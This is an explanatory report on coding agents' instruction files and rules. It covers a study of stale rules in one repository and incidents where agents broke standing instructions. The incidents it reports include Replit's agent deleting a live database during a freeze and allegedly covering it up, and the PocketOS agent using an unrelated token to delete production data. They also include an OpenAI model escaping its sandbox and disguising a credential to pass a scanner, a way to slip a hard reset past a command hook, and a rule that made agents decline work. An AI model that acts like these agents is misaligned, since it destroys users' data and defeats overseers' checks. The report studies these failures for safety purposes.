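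The task descriptions also supply information that agents on real projects often lack, which leaves less for an instruction file to add. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each issue into a detailed specification, because the originals were often too vague to test, and Lulla and colleagues did much the same. This makes for a fair test of coding ability, but when a developer types "add a reset button to the settings page", the agent has to find out from somewhere else how the project names its components and where it stores settings, or guess if nobody has written that down.

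The benchmarks also don't capture mistakes that later agents copy. Each task starts from code that people wrote and reviewed. If an agent duplicates a shared function, its change passes, and the benchmark discards the change before another agent can copy the duplicate. A rule against such duplicates therefore has no measurable value on the first task, though it may help a great deal by the hundredth. Other rules, such as Vasilopoulos's rules on saved data, apply only occasionally but matter when they do.

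The costs, by contrast, are immediate. With GPT-5.2, the developers' files in the Zurich experiment added 16 cents per task, or $160 over a thousand tasks. A project would recover that if the file prevented a few long debugging sessions over several months, but an experiment that ends after each task would not measure those savings.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, discussed in the next section, comes closer to real use by replaying a project's own failures with and without the rules that followed them. A fuller test would give agents the same hundred requests in two copies of one repository, with the instruction file in only one. Each copy would keep its agents' mistakes, as a real project does. Reviewers who did not know which copy had the file could then judge how easy each was to change. Researchers would have to repeat the whole sequence many times, because a single early error can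 affect everything after it, as Dhuri found with four applications and chains of only three steps.

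## Six weeks of agent failures and outdated rules in one repository

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, published in October 2026, Hassan Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tracks the rules of one repository over six weeks of daily use and then tests whether five of his fixes were still needed.

The repository holds text documents and small Python scripts for Aliabadi's own job applications, language study and administrative deadlines, not commercial software. Claude Code and Google's Antigravity edited it on his laptop, and a third agent ran scheduled jobs on a server. Between 4 September and 15 October 2026, the repository received 912 commits, many of them automatic syncs. Aliabadi designed the system, wrote most of the fixes, chose what to test and settled doubtful cases himself. Outsiders can't inspect the repository because it contains private records.

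Whenever an agent made a mistake that might recur, he required the fix to become a prose rule or a code check, with the reason recorded in a log. Agents could add records freely but needed his approval to change a rule, skill or check. By the end, Git ran 17 checks on every commit, a hook inspected every shell command for destructive operations, and an agent audited the documents once a month, but nothing in the system retired old rules.

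### The 118 failures

Claude Sonnet 5.5 listed the failures from the commits, logs, audit reports and Aliabadi's diary, and Claude Opus 5.5 classified the failures again without seeing the first labels. The list leaves out mistakes that Aliabadi corrected in conversation and never logged.

| Kind of failure | Failures | Happened again after the fix | Did not | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
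| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Fault in an agent tool or its provider | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Synchronisation and simultaneous edits | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken rule | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk to secrets or privacy | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Malformed output or crash | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 14 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Stale documentation is the largest category in the table because of a single day. On 14 October, two audits of the whole repository found 38 stale statements, which Aliabadi recorded as 35 failures, nearly three times as many as in the rest of the study. Without that day, stale documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures, and wrong facts become the largest category. Neither count gives the true rate, because the 35 failures had been in the repository for some time before anyone looked, and nobody searched as thoroughly for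 the other kinds.

The recurrence figures are even weaker. The study counted a failure as gone only if at least seven days had passed since its fix. It ended too soon to tell for 53 failures, and the records contain no evidence either way for another 18. The study also counts any later failure "of the same kind" as a recurrence, and that category seems broad for stale documentation. If a check stopped skill counts from going out of date, an outdated file name might still count as a recurrence.

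### Why stale text kept coming back

On 24 September, Aliabadi added a check for files that have to change together. Counts of skills and scripts then went out of date, so he added checks for those on 3 October. Next, documents referred to scripts by their old names, which he dealt with on 9 October. The audits of 14 October found other kinds of outdated content. Each time, a new kind appeared within one to nine days.

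The checks worked, but each compared only two things, such as the folder count in a document and the number of folders on disk. Renaming a script leaves that count correct but makes a sentence in another file wrong, and the agent that renames it may do its own task perfectly without ever opening that file. A repository also has far more sentences that can go out of date than anyone will write checks for.

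Outdated rules matter because agents follow them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. When Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol added a feature, 90.1% of their choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

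Xu and Wu reversed this by adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. But in all 40 projects, the code was right where the two disagreed. If a team has just written a better rule but not yet converted its old code, agents given the same instruction would go on copying the old code, which is how poor patterns spread at OpenAI.

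A model can notice that a fact has changed and still fail to act on the change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 scenarios from everyday conversations with an assistant, not from code. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. The model then has to respond to three prompts: a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work, a request that assumes they do (for a bike maintenance plan), and a neutral request for a commuting plan. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When the new information was about the same fact, such as a new address, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of the requests that assumed the old fact. When the change was indirect, as with the broken leg, these figures fell to 69% and 14%.

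These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The indirect cases resemble renaming a script, which makes a sentence elsewhere wrong even though the change doesn't refer to that sentence. As a remedy, Chao and colleagues propose reviewing older memories when new information arrives instead of when somebody asks a question. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%. A check at commit also runs when the change is made, but it covers only the facts that somebody thought to encode.

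### What an audit finds

To test the monthly audit, Aliabadi copied the repository as it stood on 14 October, just before three commits that corrected 47 stale statements. He planted another 20 errors, such as dead file paths, wrong counts and a changed deadline, and hid his edits from Git's list of changes. Three models each audited the copy three times.

| Model | Real stale statements found per run | Planted errors found per run |
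|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.2% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.1% | 83.3% |

Opus passed its file reading to smaller Haiku agents, which may be why it did worse than Sonnet on the real statements.

The findings were nearly always correct, with 8 false alarms across all nine runs. A project can therefore act on an audit's findings, but a clean report doesn't mean the documents are up to date. Repeating the audit has limited benefit because the Sonnet runs tended to miss the same statements. Three Sonnet runs together found 64% of the 47 statements, whereas they would have found about 87% if each run had missed statements at random. Every run by every model missed the same 12 statements.

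The audits found errors most reliably when two current files disagreed. Across all nine runs, they found 30 of the 37 statements that another file contradicted, but just 2 of the 5 that could be found wrong only by checking the Git history. Among the planted errors, every run caught all the wrong schedules, but the runs missed wrong descriptions of what a script does two times out of three.

Planted errors were much easier to find than real ones, so a project that tests its audit only with planted errors will overestimate how well the audit works. Even the 49.6% is probably too high. An earlier audit by an agent had already found 22 of the 47 statements, so the answer key is skewed towards statements that agents can detect. The nine runs also found 9 real stale statements that were missing from the key.

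### A cap on the main file

The repository's AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. On 18 September, Aliabadi added a check that limits its size, and by the end of the study it was down to 1,435 words. Many of the rules had moved into skills and into instruction files for particular folders, as vendors recommend, so agents had less to read at the start of each session. But the project had no fewer rules to maintain. Its total rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days, and kept growing for several days after Aliabadi added the limit.

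On 24 September Aliabadi merged repeated rules and cut long explanations, which reduced the total by 32% to 11,877 words. By 15 October the total was back up to 15,122. Chakrabarti found the same pattern of rewriting and regrowth across public repositories. Aliabadi's rules did grow more slowly after the cut, at about 155 words a day compared with nearly 700 before. He had also been logging the reason for each fix from the start, but somebody still has to use those reasons to delete rules.

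### Five failures replayed

Aliabadi then took five past failures and recreated the repository as it had been just before each fix. He made two copies of each version, one without the fix and one with only that fix added, and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times in each copy.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated skill counts after adding a skill | check at commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2, one run declined |
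| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | prose rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| An em dash in a cover letter | check at commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| A hard reset that wiped unsaved notes | hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Run-time estimates at least twice too long | prose rule | all declined | all declined |

Only the skill counts differed between runs with and without the check. Without it, the agent added the new skill every time but left one or two counts wrong elsewhere. With it, Git rejected the first commit and listed the lines with wrong counts, and the agent corrected them. Because only five runs finished, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.10). The result is still believable because the check compares two numbers and nothing else would have prompted the agent to look for wrong counts.

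For the reversed decision, the fix was a rule to read the newest log entry first. Sonnet 5.5 read the newest entry first in all six runs, with or without the rule. This is the only scenario that removed a prose rule and put the agent in the situation the rule was written for.

The remaining scenarios provide less evidence about whether the fixes are needed. Both copies contained a written ban on em dashes, so the test covered only the check. In the reset scenario, the agent found a half-finished Git operation and unsaved notes, and in every run it saved the notes to a file before fixing the problem. It never tried the destructive command, so the hook had nothing to block. The fifth scenario produced no estimates to judge because another rule made the agent decline the task.

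Aliabadi repeated the cover-letter and estimation tasks with other models. Without the check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed a letter with an em dash in one of three runs. Sonnet 5 wrote one in a run with the check, which rejected it. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote none. Sonnet 4.5 estimated at least double the real time in two of three runs without the rule and in two of three with it. Sonnet 5 declined all six estimation tasks. Gemini declined three and estimated less than double the real time in the other three.

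Three runs can't show that a failure has gone away. An agent that made the mistake in half of all runs would have a one in eight chance of avoiding it three times in a row. At the 95% confidence level, zero failures in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. The original failures also happened with Claude Opus models and in Antigravity, whereas the main replay used Sonnet. The replay therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a model upgrade. A reconstructed prompt may also lack whatever triggered the mistake. The study's main conclusion, that rules can outlast the failures that prompted them, therefore rests largely on one prose rule and the three runs without it.

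### Failures caused by the safeguards

The hook that guards shell commands searches for forbidden text. It blocked a harmless edit to the documentation because the command quoted a forbidden operation, and the same false alarm recurred weeks later. An agent could also get a hard reset past it by putting another Git option before the word "reset". In 74 logged sessions, the hook blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the shared history. The logs are not enough to determine how many of those commands would have done harm.

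Another safeguard disrupted the agents' work. Aliabadi set a timer to fetch the latest version in the background so that agents on the laptop wouldn't edit outdated copies. Each time, it set aside any unsaved edits, updated the files and put the edits back. It did this 197 times, sometimes during an agent's session, and some of those updates caused conflicts. The problem resembles the stashed changes in the Bun port, except that here the safeguard stashed them. On 14 October he made the timer wait while an agent was active.

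The rule that spoiled the estimation test is that agents should decline non-essential work when a deadline is close. The replay used old copies of the repository but the computer's real date, 19 October, so old deadlines looked imminent. As a result, Sonnet 5.5 declined the work in 7 of its 30 runs. This was a fault in the experiment, and the rule may work well in normal use. But the failure shows that a sensible rule can stop work when it relies on outdated information.

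Safeguards can do much worse damage when an automatic process writes them for one kind of task. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) had two programs repeatedly revise an agent's harness, first for one type of task and then for another. After the first stage, the better bug-fixing harness solved 96% of 50 bug-fixing tasks. When the programs then revised their harnesses for writing tests, the agents lost nearly all their ability to fix bugs. The new harness rejected any change outside the test files, which is appropriate for writing tests but makes it impossible to repair the code. Adding only that check to the 96% harness reduced its score to zero.

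The experiment used one model and small samples, and the programs had no instruction to protect the earlier skill. A team that knew its agents also fixed bugs would be unlikely to add such a check. But the result somewhat weakens the case for code checks over prose rules, because an agent can ignore a prose rule that plainly doesn't fit the task, while a bad check blocks it every time.

Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, call this kind of loss harness-level forgetting, because the harness changes while the model stays the same. To limit it, they keep a set of past tasks and reject a change to the harness if too many tasks that the current version solves fail under the new one. On a series of reasoning tasks, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.39 points when they allowed no such losses and 3.45 points when they set no limit. Final accuracy was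 highest when they allowed one loss, so the strictest limit also kept out some useful changes. None of the tasks involved code, but a software project could build such a set from its own past work.

### Retesting rules after an upgrade

Aliabadi proposes that every rule should list the model that made it necessary and a date for retesting it. After an upgrade, the project would rerun the original task without the rule and archive the rule if the result stayed the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends giving each rule an owner, a reason, a review trigger and a deletion condition. The aim is to find project rules that have become unnecessary, as Anthropic's context resets did.

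The best evidence for retesting comes from a tool that measures the effect of rules and skills by running tasks with and without them. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, used it in a small repository built for the purpose, whose conventions Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke. One set of rules and skills raised Haiku's success rate by 66.7 percentage points. The same set added 5.6 points with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, which may be due to chance, and the tool flagged two of the set's four items as removable.

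When Giampieri planted four items with known right answers, the tool gave the expected verdict on only two. It kept one useless skill, which the agent never opened, because two tasks happened to succeed less often without it.

Aliabadi's 30 replays took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55. A project would need about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure occurs in fewer than 1% of runs. At the same price, those runs would cost about $35, which is affordable when testing for a rare but serious failure such as wiping unsaved notes. It is harder to construct a task that could realistically lead the agent to make the mistake. Three hundred runs like those in the reset scenario would provide good evidence about how agents handle that situation, but they would not test the hook.

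A rule can look unnecessary if it is never needed during testing. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) show this in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, using skills for controlling devices such as home cameras. They had a program delete each instruction that the agent could complete permitted tasks without. It removed over 94% of the instructions, including rules about consent, which weren't needed because everyone in the test tasks had already consented. When they repeated the requests with consent or another condition missing, GPT-5.6 Sol took no forbidden action in 108 attempts with the full skills and 43 with the shortened ones. Coding projects also have rules that ordinary tasks seldom require, such as asking before deleting data.

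If removing a rule makes no difference, the model may no longer need it, or the rule may never have worked. *Beyond Gain* (2026) therefore recommends retiring a skill when the model succeeds without it, not merely when removing it changes nothing. For example, Sonnet 4.5's run-time estimates were just as bad with the rule as without it, so the rule could go, but the problem would still need a different fix. The paper also recommends judging each model separately. In a repository like Aliabadi's, where agents from two vendors share rules, a rule that one model no longer needs may still be preventing mistakes by the other.

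## Agents that broke standing instructions

The outdated rules in Aliabadi's repository mostly wasted his time. In the incidents below, an agent deleted live data or published a company's internal work despite a standing instruction not to.

A standing instruction can fail in four ways. Suppose a developer tells an agent, "Don't change the database this week." The harness may never load the rule, for instance because it is in a file the harness doesn't read. Compaction may remove the rule from the context window. The agent may still have the rule in context but give it less weight than the task, and change a table because a test won't pass otherwise. Or the agent may think the rule covers only the live database when the developer meant every database.

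The remedy depends on why the agent broke the rule. Moving the rule into a file that the harness reloads helps if compaction removed it, but not if the agent misread it. To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs the exact text the model had when it acted. The public accounts consist largely of excerpts and what the agent wrote afterwards, so readers can judge only which cause is most likely.

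### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with the coding agent from Replit, a platform for writing and running software. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database during a declared code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. Nolan (2025) reported the case for Fortune in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*.

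The freeze was a rule stated in words, and Lemkin had given it to the agent, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a directive to show all proposed changes before making them. The app and its database of business contacts were both on Replit, and the agent could change either.

The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. He believed it at first, although The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Replit did recover the data, and its chief executive apologised. According to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, the company separated databases and made rollbacks safer. Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up the deletion with made-up reports and user data.

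The day after the deletion, Lemkin complained in a post that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". If so, the agent broke the rule several times, which makes it less likely that a single summary lost the instruction. The agent probably had the instruction and gave the task more weight, but compaction could have removed it during nine days of work, and nothing published rules that out.

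### A staging task that deleted production data

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. An AI agent deleted its production database on Friday, 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It looked for another and found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the production data. The call took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and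 didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data, but by Sunday it had done so. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, for ABC News, that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane.

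Railway disputed parts of Crane's account. Crane had written that every token had full power. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already create tokens limited to one project or one environment, but concedes that the company's set-up process made the broadest token the easiest to create. Crane's complaint also holds in one respect, because even the narrower tokens were not limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains.

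They also disagreed about backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both. According to Abdelwahab, the company also kept disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its dashboard, but it immediately erased those deleted through the older interface the agent used. Railway then extended the delay to that interface and also delayed the deletion of backups.

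When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted two rules. One, in capitals and with a swear word, was never to guess. The other prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane found the wording consistent with Cursor's system prompt (the standing instructions a vendor gives the model) and his own project rules. Gizmodo also treats both as instructions the agent had received.

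The agent could quote the rules shortly afterwards, so the harness had very likely loaded them and compaction had not removed them. The second rule didn't literally apply, because deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, though the rule's author would surely have wanted it to. The rule against guessing did apply, but it only helps an agent that recognises when it is guessing, and this agent wrote that it had assumed the volume belonged to staging. The evidence therefore fits a mixture of two causes: the agent gave the task more weight than a rule, and it read a rule more narrowly than its author meant.

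Anthropic had seen similar behaviour among its own engineers' agents. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that met a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens without asking. The company calls an agent "overeager" when it pursues the user's goal beyond what the user would approve. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake about how much an action will affect, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. The PocketOS agent seems to have been overeager and also to have misjudged what its action would affect.

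### A model that published its result

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an incident in which a model broke an instruction about where to post its results, though nobody lost data. OpenAI was testing an internal model built to work alone for very long periods on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post results only to Slack, the company's chat tool. The model found an improvement and submitted it as a pull request on GitHub, as the contest's instructions required.

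The agent was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. After about an hour, it found a weakness and got out. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record submissions cite it. One of these was by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

The two instructions conflicted, and the model followed the one that came with the task. OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether the Slack instruction was still in the model's context by then. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training for this kept the model following them for longer. But earlier models had apparently attempted the pull request too, and had given up when the sandbox stopped them. This suggests that the conflict mattered more than forgetting, and that the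 Slack instruction had been failing for some time without anyone noticing.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. When the company replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. OpenAI gives no figures and rates everything the safeguards missed as low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model could stop on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI has since restored limited access and reports no serious evasion of the safeguards.

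### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Crane and Lemkin each confronted their agent and published its reply. A language model answers "Why did you do that?" as it answers any other question, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. That conversation may include the commands the model ran, but not a dependable record of what led it to run them.

An agent's explanation also depends on how it is asked. Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" An apology for breaking the freeze would be a natural reply, whatever went wrong. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", which a person might say after such a mistake, but which doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, although the rule it quoted at greatest length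 was about Git.

Some of what an agent writes after an incident can be checked, such as the wording of a rule or the time of a command. Replit's agent was wrong about the most important checkable point, whether the data could be recovered. What a model writes while it is working is usually more informative. In another of OpenAI's incidents, the internal model disguised a credential to get it past a scanner, and its reasoning at the time explicitly stated that purpose.

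An agent's account of its actions can mislead whoever judges them. Anthropic built a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks each of Claude's actions, and withholds Claude's messages from it so that Claude can't talk it into approving something dangerous. When Anthropic gave the classifier those messages and the output of Claude's tools, it did worse at catching overeager actions.

### Constraints lost in compaction

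Two studies from 2026 tested directly whether compaction removes rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with an incident reported in February. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, was using an agent called OpenClaw, and it deleted her e-mails. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, also describes the incident.

The researchers gave a mailbox to an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b and asked it to suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message such as "continue", which did not give it permission to delete anything.

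| | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Agents deleted e-mails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it had kept it (8%). Compaction therefore caused most of the damage, but the third row of the table shows that restoring the text didn't fully undo it. In one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam e-mails. An agent with such a summary has a rule that conflicts with its apparent task, and it sometimes follows the task instead of the rule.

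Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 constraints into 150 long conversations, 50 each of chat, tool use and research. On average, 17% survived compaction. The survival rate ranged from zero, for a method that keeps only the latest five turns, to 98%, for GPT-5.4-mini in its best setting. In its worst setting, the same model kept 6.7%. Many of the conversations were made by joining separate ones, which may make a lone instruction look less important than it would in a real project. On 126 constraints taken from real GitHub issues, each paired with the work of the coding agent that had resolved the issue, no method kept more than 28.6%.

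Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on longer work, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the agent OpenCode. In one of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, agents rebuild programs under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original or wrapped around it. On average, the first compaction summary omitted about one of the three rules, and about two were missing by the tenth.

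This had almost no effect on the agents' scores. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest setting and at most about twice at the highest. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored much the same at every setting. Only GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest of the four models, did clearly worse, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on a test of reproducing research papers.

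The researchers attribute this to where the information is kept. An agent that forgets its progress can reread its own files, but it can't recover a forgotten rule that existed only in the conversation. In real sessions between developers and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone (such as "don't touch the payment code") about six times as often as descriptions of what to build (such as "make the button blue").

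The ProgramBench figures come from only two programs, and a language model judged which rules the summaries had kept. Agents also don't always break a rule that has been lost. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction. The risk is greatest when the task leads the agent towards the forbidden action.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had a separate program collect the user's constraints and add them to every summary. The summaries then kept over 90% of the constraints, and a model given these summaries chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of cases. The test offered only two answers, so guessing would have scored about half. Agents doing real work may do worse. A developer can get some of the same benefit by writing lasting constraints in the instruction file, which Claude Code rereads after compaction.

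### Drift in long sessions

An agent can stop following a rule that is still in its context. *Governance Decay* (2026) calls this attention dilution, in which text in a long context has less influence on the model, and distinguishes it from compaction deleting the rule. It cites Gamage (2026), who found that instructions not to do something weaken as a conversation grows. McMillan's finding that compliance declined over successive functions in one session may be a small example of the same effect. *Governance Decay* also describes an attack in which someone influences the compaction summary so that it omits a legitimate constraint.

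Agents sometimes break instructions for reasons other than forgetting them. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested agents in OpenCode on multi-step coding tasks with a constraint in their system prompt. The agents broke some constraints much more readily than others. The study identifies three likely factors: how well the constraint agrees with the values the model learned in training, pressure from the environment to break it, and how much context has built up. For example, an order to log customers' passwords would conflict with what most models have learned about privacy. An agent that disobeys such an order may be doing what its developers would want, but the project still can't rely on the rule.

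An agent can also start to drift from its instructions because of the work it inherits. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents ran a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, aiming to make a profit. Recent models kept to that aim under direct pressure, but often strayed from it when they took over from a weaker agent that had already done so. Models that were good at ranking one instruction above another weren't reliably better at resisting. The task wasn't coding, but coding projects regularly hand work from one model to another, and a handoff file can pass on bad habits along with the list of unfinished features.

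*ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 long, real coding sessions that users of Claude Code and Codex had agreed to share. It tested 23 models on one representative session and found that even leading models moved away from their usual manner as an assistant. This is only indirect evidence that a long session changes how a model behaves, because a change of manner is not a broken rule.

### Credentials, environments and backups

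A prose rule works only if the model has the text, reads it as its author meant and gives it enough weight. A credential without permission to delete the database works even when those conditions aren't met, because the server refuses the request. If the PocketOS agent had found a token limited to the staging environment, it could have made the same wrong guess about the volume and received an error message. Crane drew the same lesson, writing that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

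Separate environments limit the damage in a similar way, but only if the credentials are separate too. The agent at PocketOS was working in a staging environment, but a powerful token in a file gave it access to production. This is a good reason to keep tokens where the agent's code can't reach them, as Anthropic's hosted service does.

People can also confuse an agent about which environment it is working in. According to Fortune (2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when a small set-up mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to tell live systems from copies. The agent erased the production network, services and a database with years of course data. A rule against deleting production systems would not have helped, since the agent was supposedly cleaning up copies. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and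 wrote that he had relied too much on the agent.

Backups protect against mistakes that every other safeguard misses. They need to be out of reach of any credential that can delete the original, and someone needs to have tested restoring them. For over a day, neither Crane nor his hosting company could tell whether a recent copy was recoverable. He would have known in advance if he had practiced a restore in March. Railway's 48-hour delay is another safeguard that works regardless of the reason for a deletion, whether it's a misread rule, a lost rule or a person's typing error.

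None of this would have helped OpenAI, because its result could not be made secret again. The sandbox was a technical barrier that had contained earlier models but failed against a more persistent one. Technical limits, like the rules in an instruction file, need retesting with each new model.

### The limits of approval prompts

As a safeguard, Claude Code long asked users by default to approve each risky action. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

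Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk, so a developer guarding a real database might do better. Still, the decline during the session is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

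Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and nearly half of active command-line users have created a rule that approves some commands automatically. People look more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests.

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to the classifier, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

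The classifier did less well on real cases. Among 52 overeager actions from Anthropic's own use, an earlier version let 17% through, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. It blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It can misread an instruction much as the agent does, for example by taking a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the shared history.

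All these figures come from the company that sells the product, which had an interest in showing that its new default was safe. Even so, the company advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A yes-or-no prompt is not enough for that review. For the PocketOS deletion, such a prompt might have shown only a request to delete a volume identified by a string of letters and digits, and a developer who knew the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it.

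## Agents in review, merging and scheduled maintenance

An approval prompt needs somebody at the keyboard to answer it. Agents now also start work when nobody is there, on a timer or in response to an event. Much of this is routine project work, such as sorting bug reports, reviewing pull requests, repairing failed builds and looking for outdated documents. OpenAI's clean-up agents and Aliabadi's monthly audit both ran on a schedule, and Anthropic now sells scheduled runs as a feature of Claude Code.

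### From trigger to pull request

Anthropic launched scheduled tasks, originally called Routines, on 14 April 2026, according to Scripps AI Enablement. A scheduled task stores a prompt, one or more repositories and a set of connectors, which are links to outside services such as Slack. A timer, a GitHub event or a web request from another program can start it.

Suppose a shop's monitoring program detects at 3 a.m. that too many checkouts are failing. It sends the task a web request containing the text of the alert. Anthropic's servers start a new session, copy the repository and give the agent the stored prompt. The alert is labelled as untrusted data, because anyone with a stolen access token could have sent it, and the agent is told to ignore any instructions in it unless the stored prompt permits following them. The agent finds the line that failed, looks for a recent commit that could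 have caused the failure and writes a fix. It pushes the fix to a branch whose name starts with "claude/" and opens a draft pull request, which the on-call engineer reviews.

A person makes most of the decisions before the run, by writing the prompt and choosing what the agent can access. The agent gets all of the owner's connectors unless the owner removes them, and it can use them to post or change things as well as read. During the run, the classifier described in the previous section normally replaces approval prompts. The run stops and waits for a person if an action matches a rule that requires asking, or if the classifier keeps blocking the agent. The stored prompt doesn't count as approval for anything the agent does later.

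A scheduled task does not guarantee that a person makes the final decision on whether to merge, because its prompt can tell the agent to push to a branch other than its own. GitHub can protect the main branch, but when the task runs on Anthropic's servers, GitHub applies the owner's permissions, so the agent can bypass the protection if the owner can. The run history is also no substitute for checking the work, because a run counts as "succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure, even if the agent couldn't do the work.

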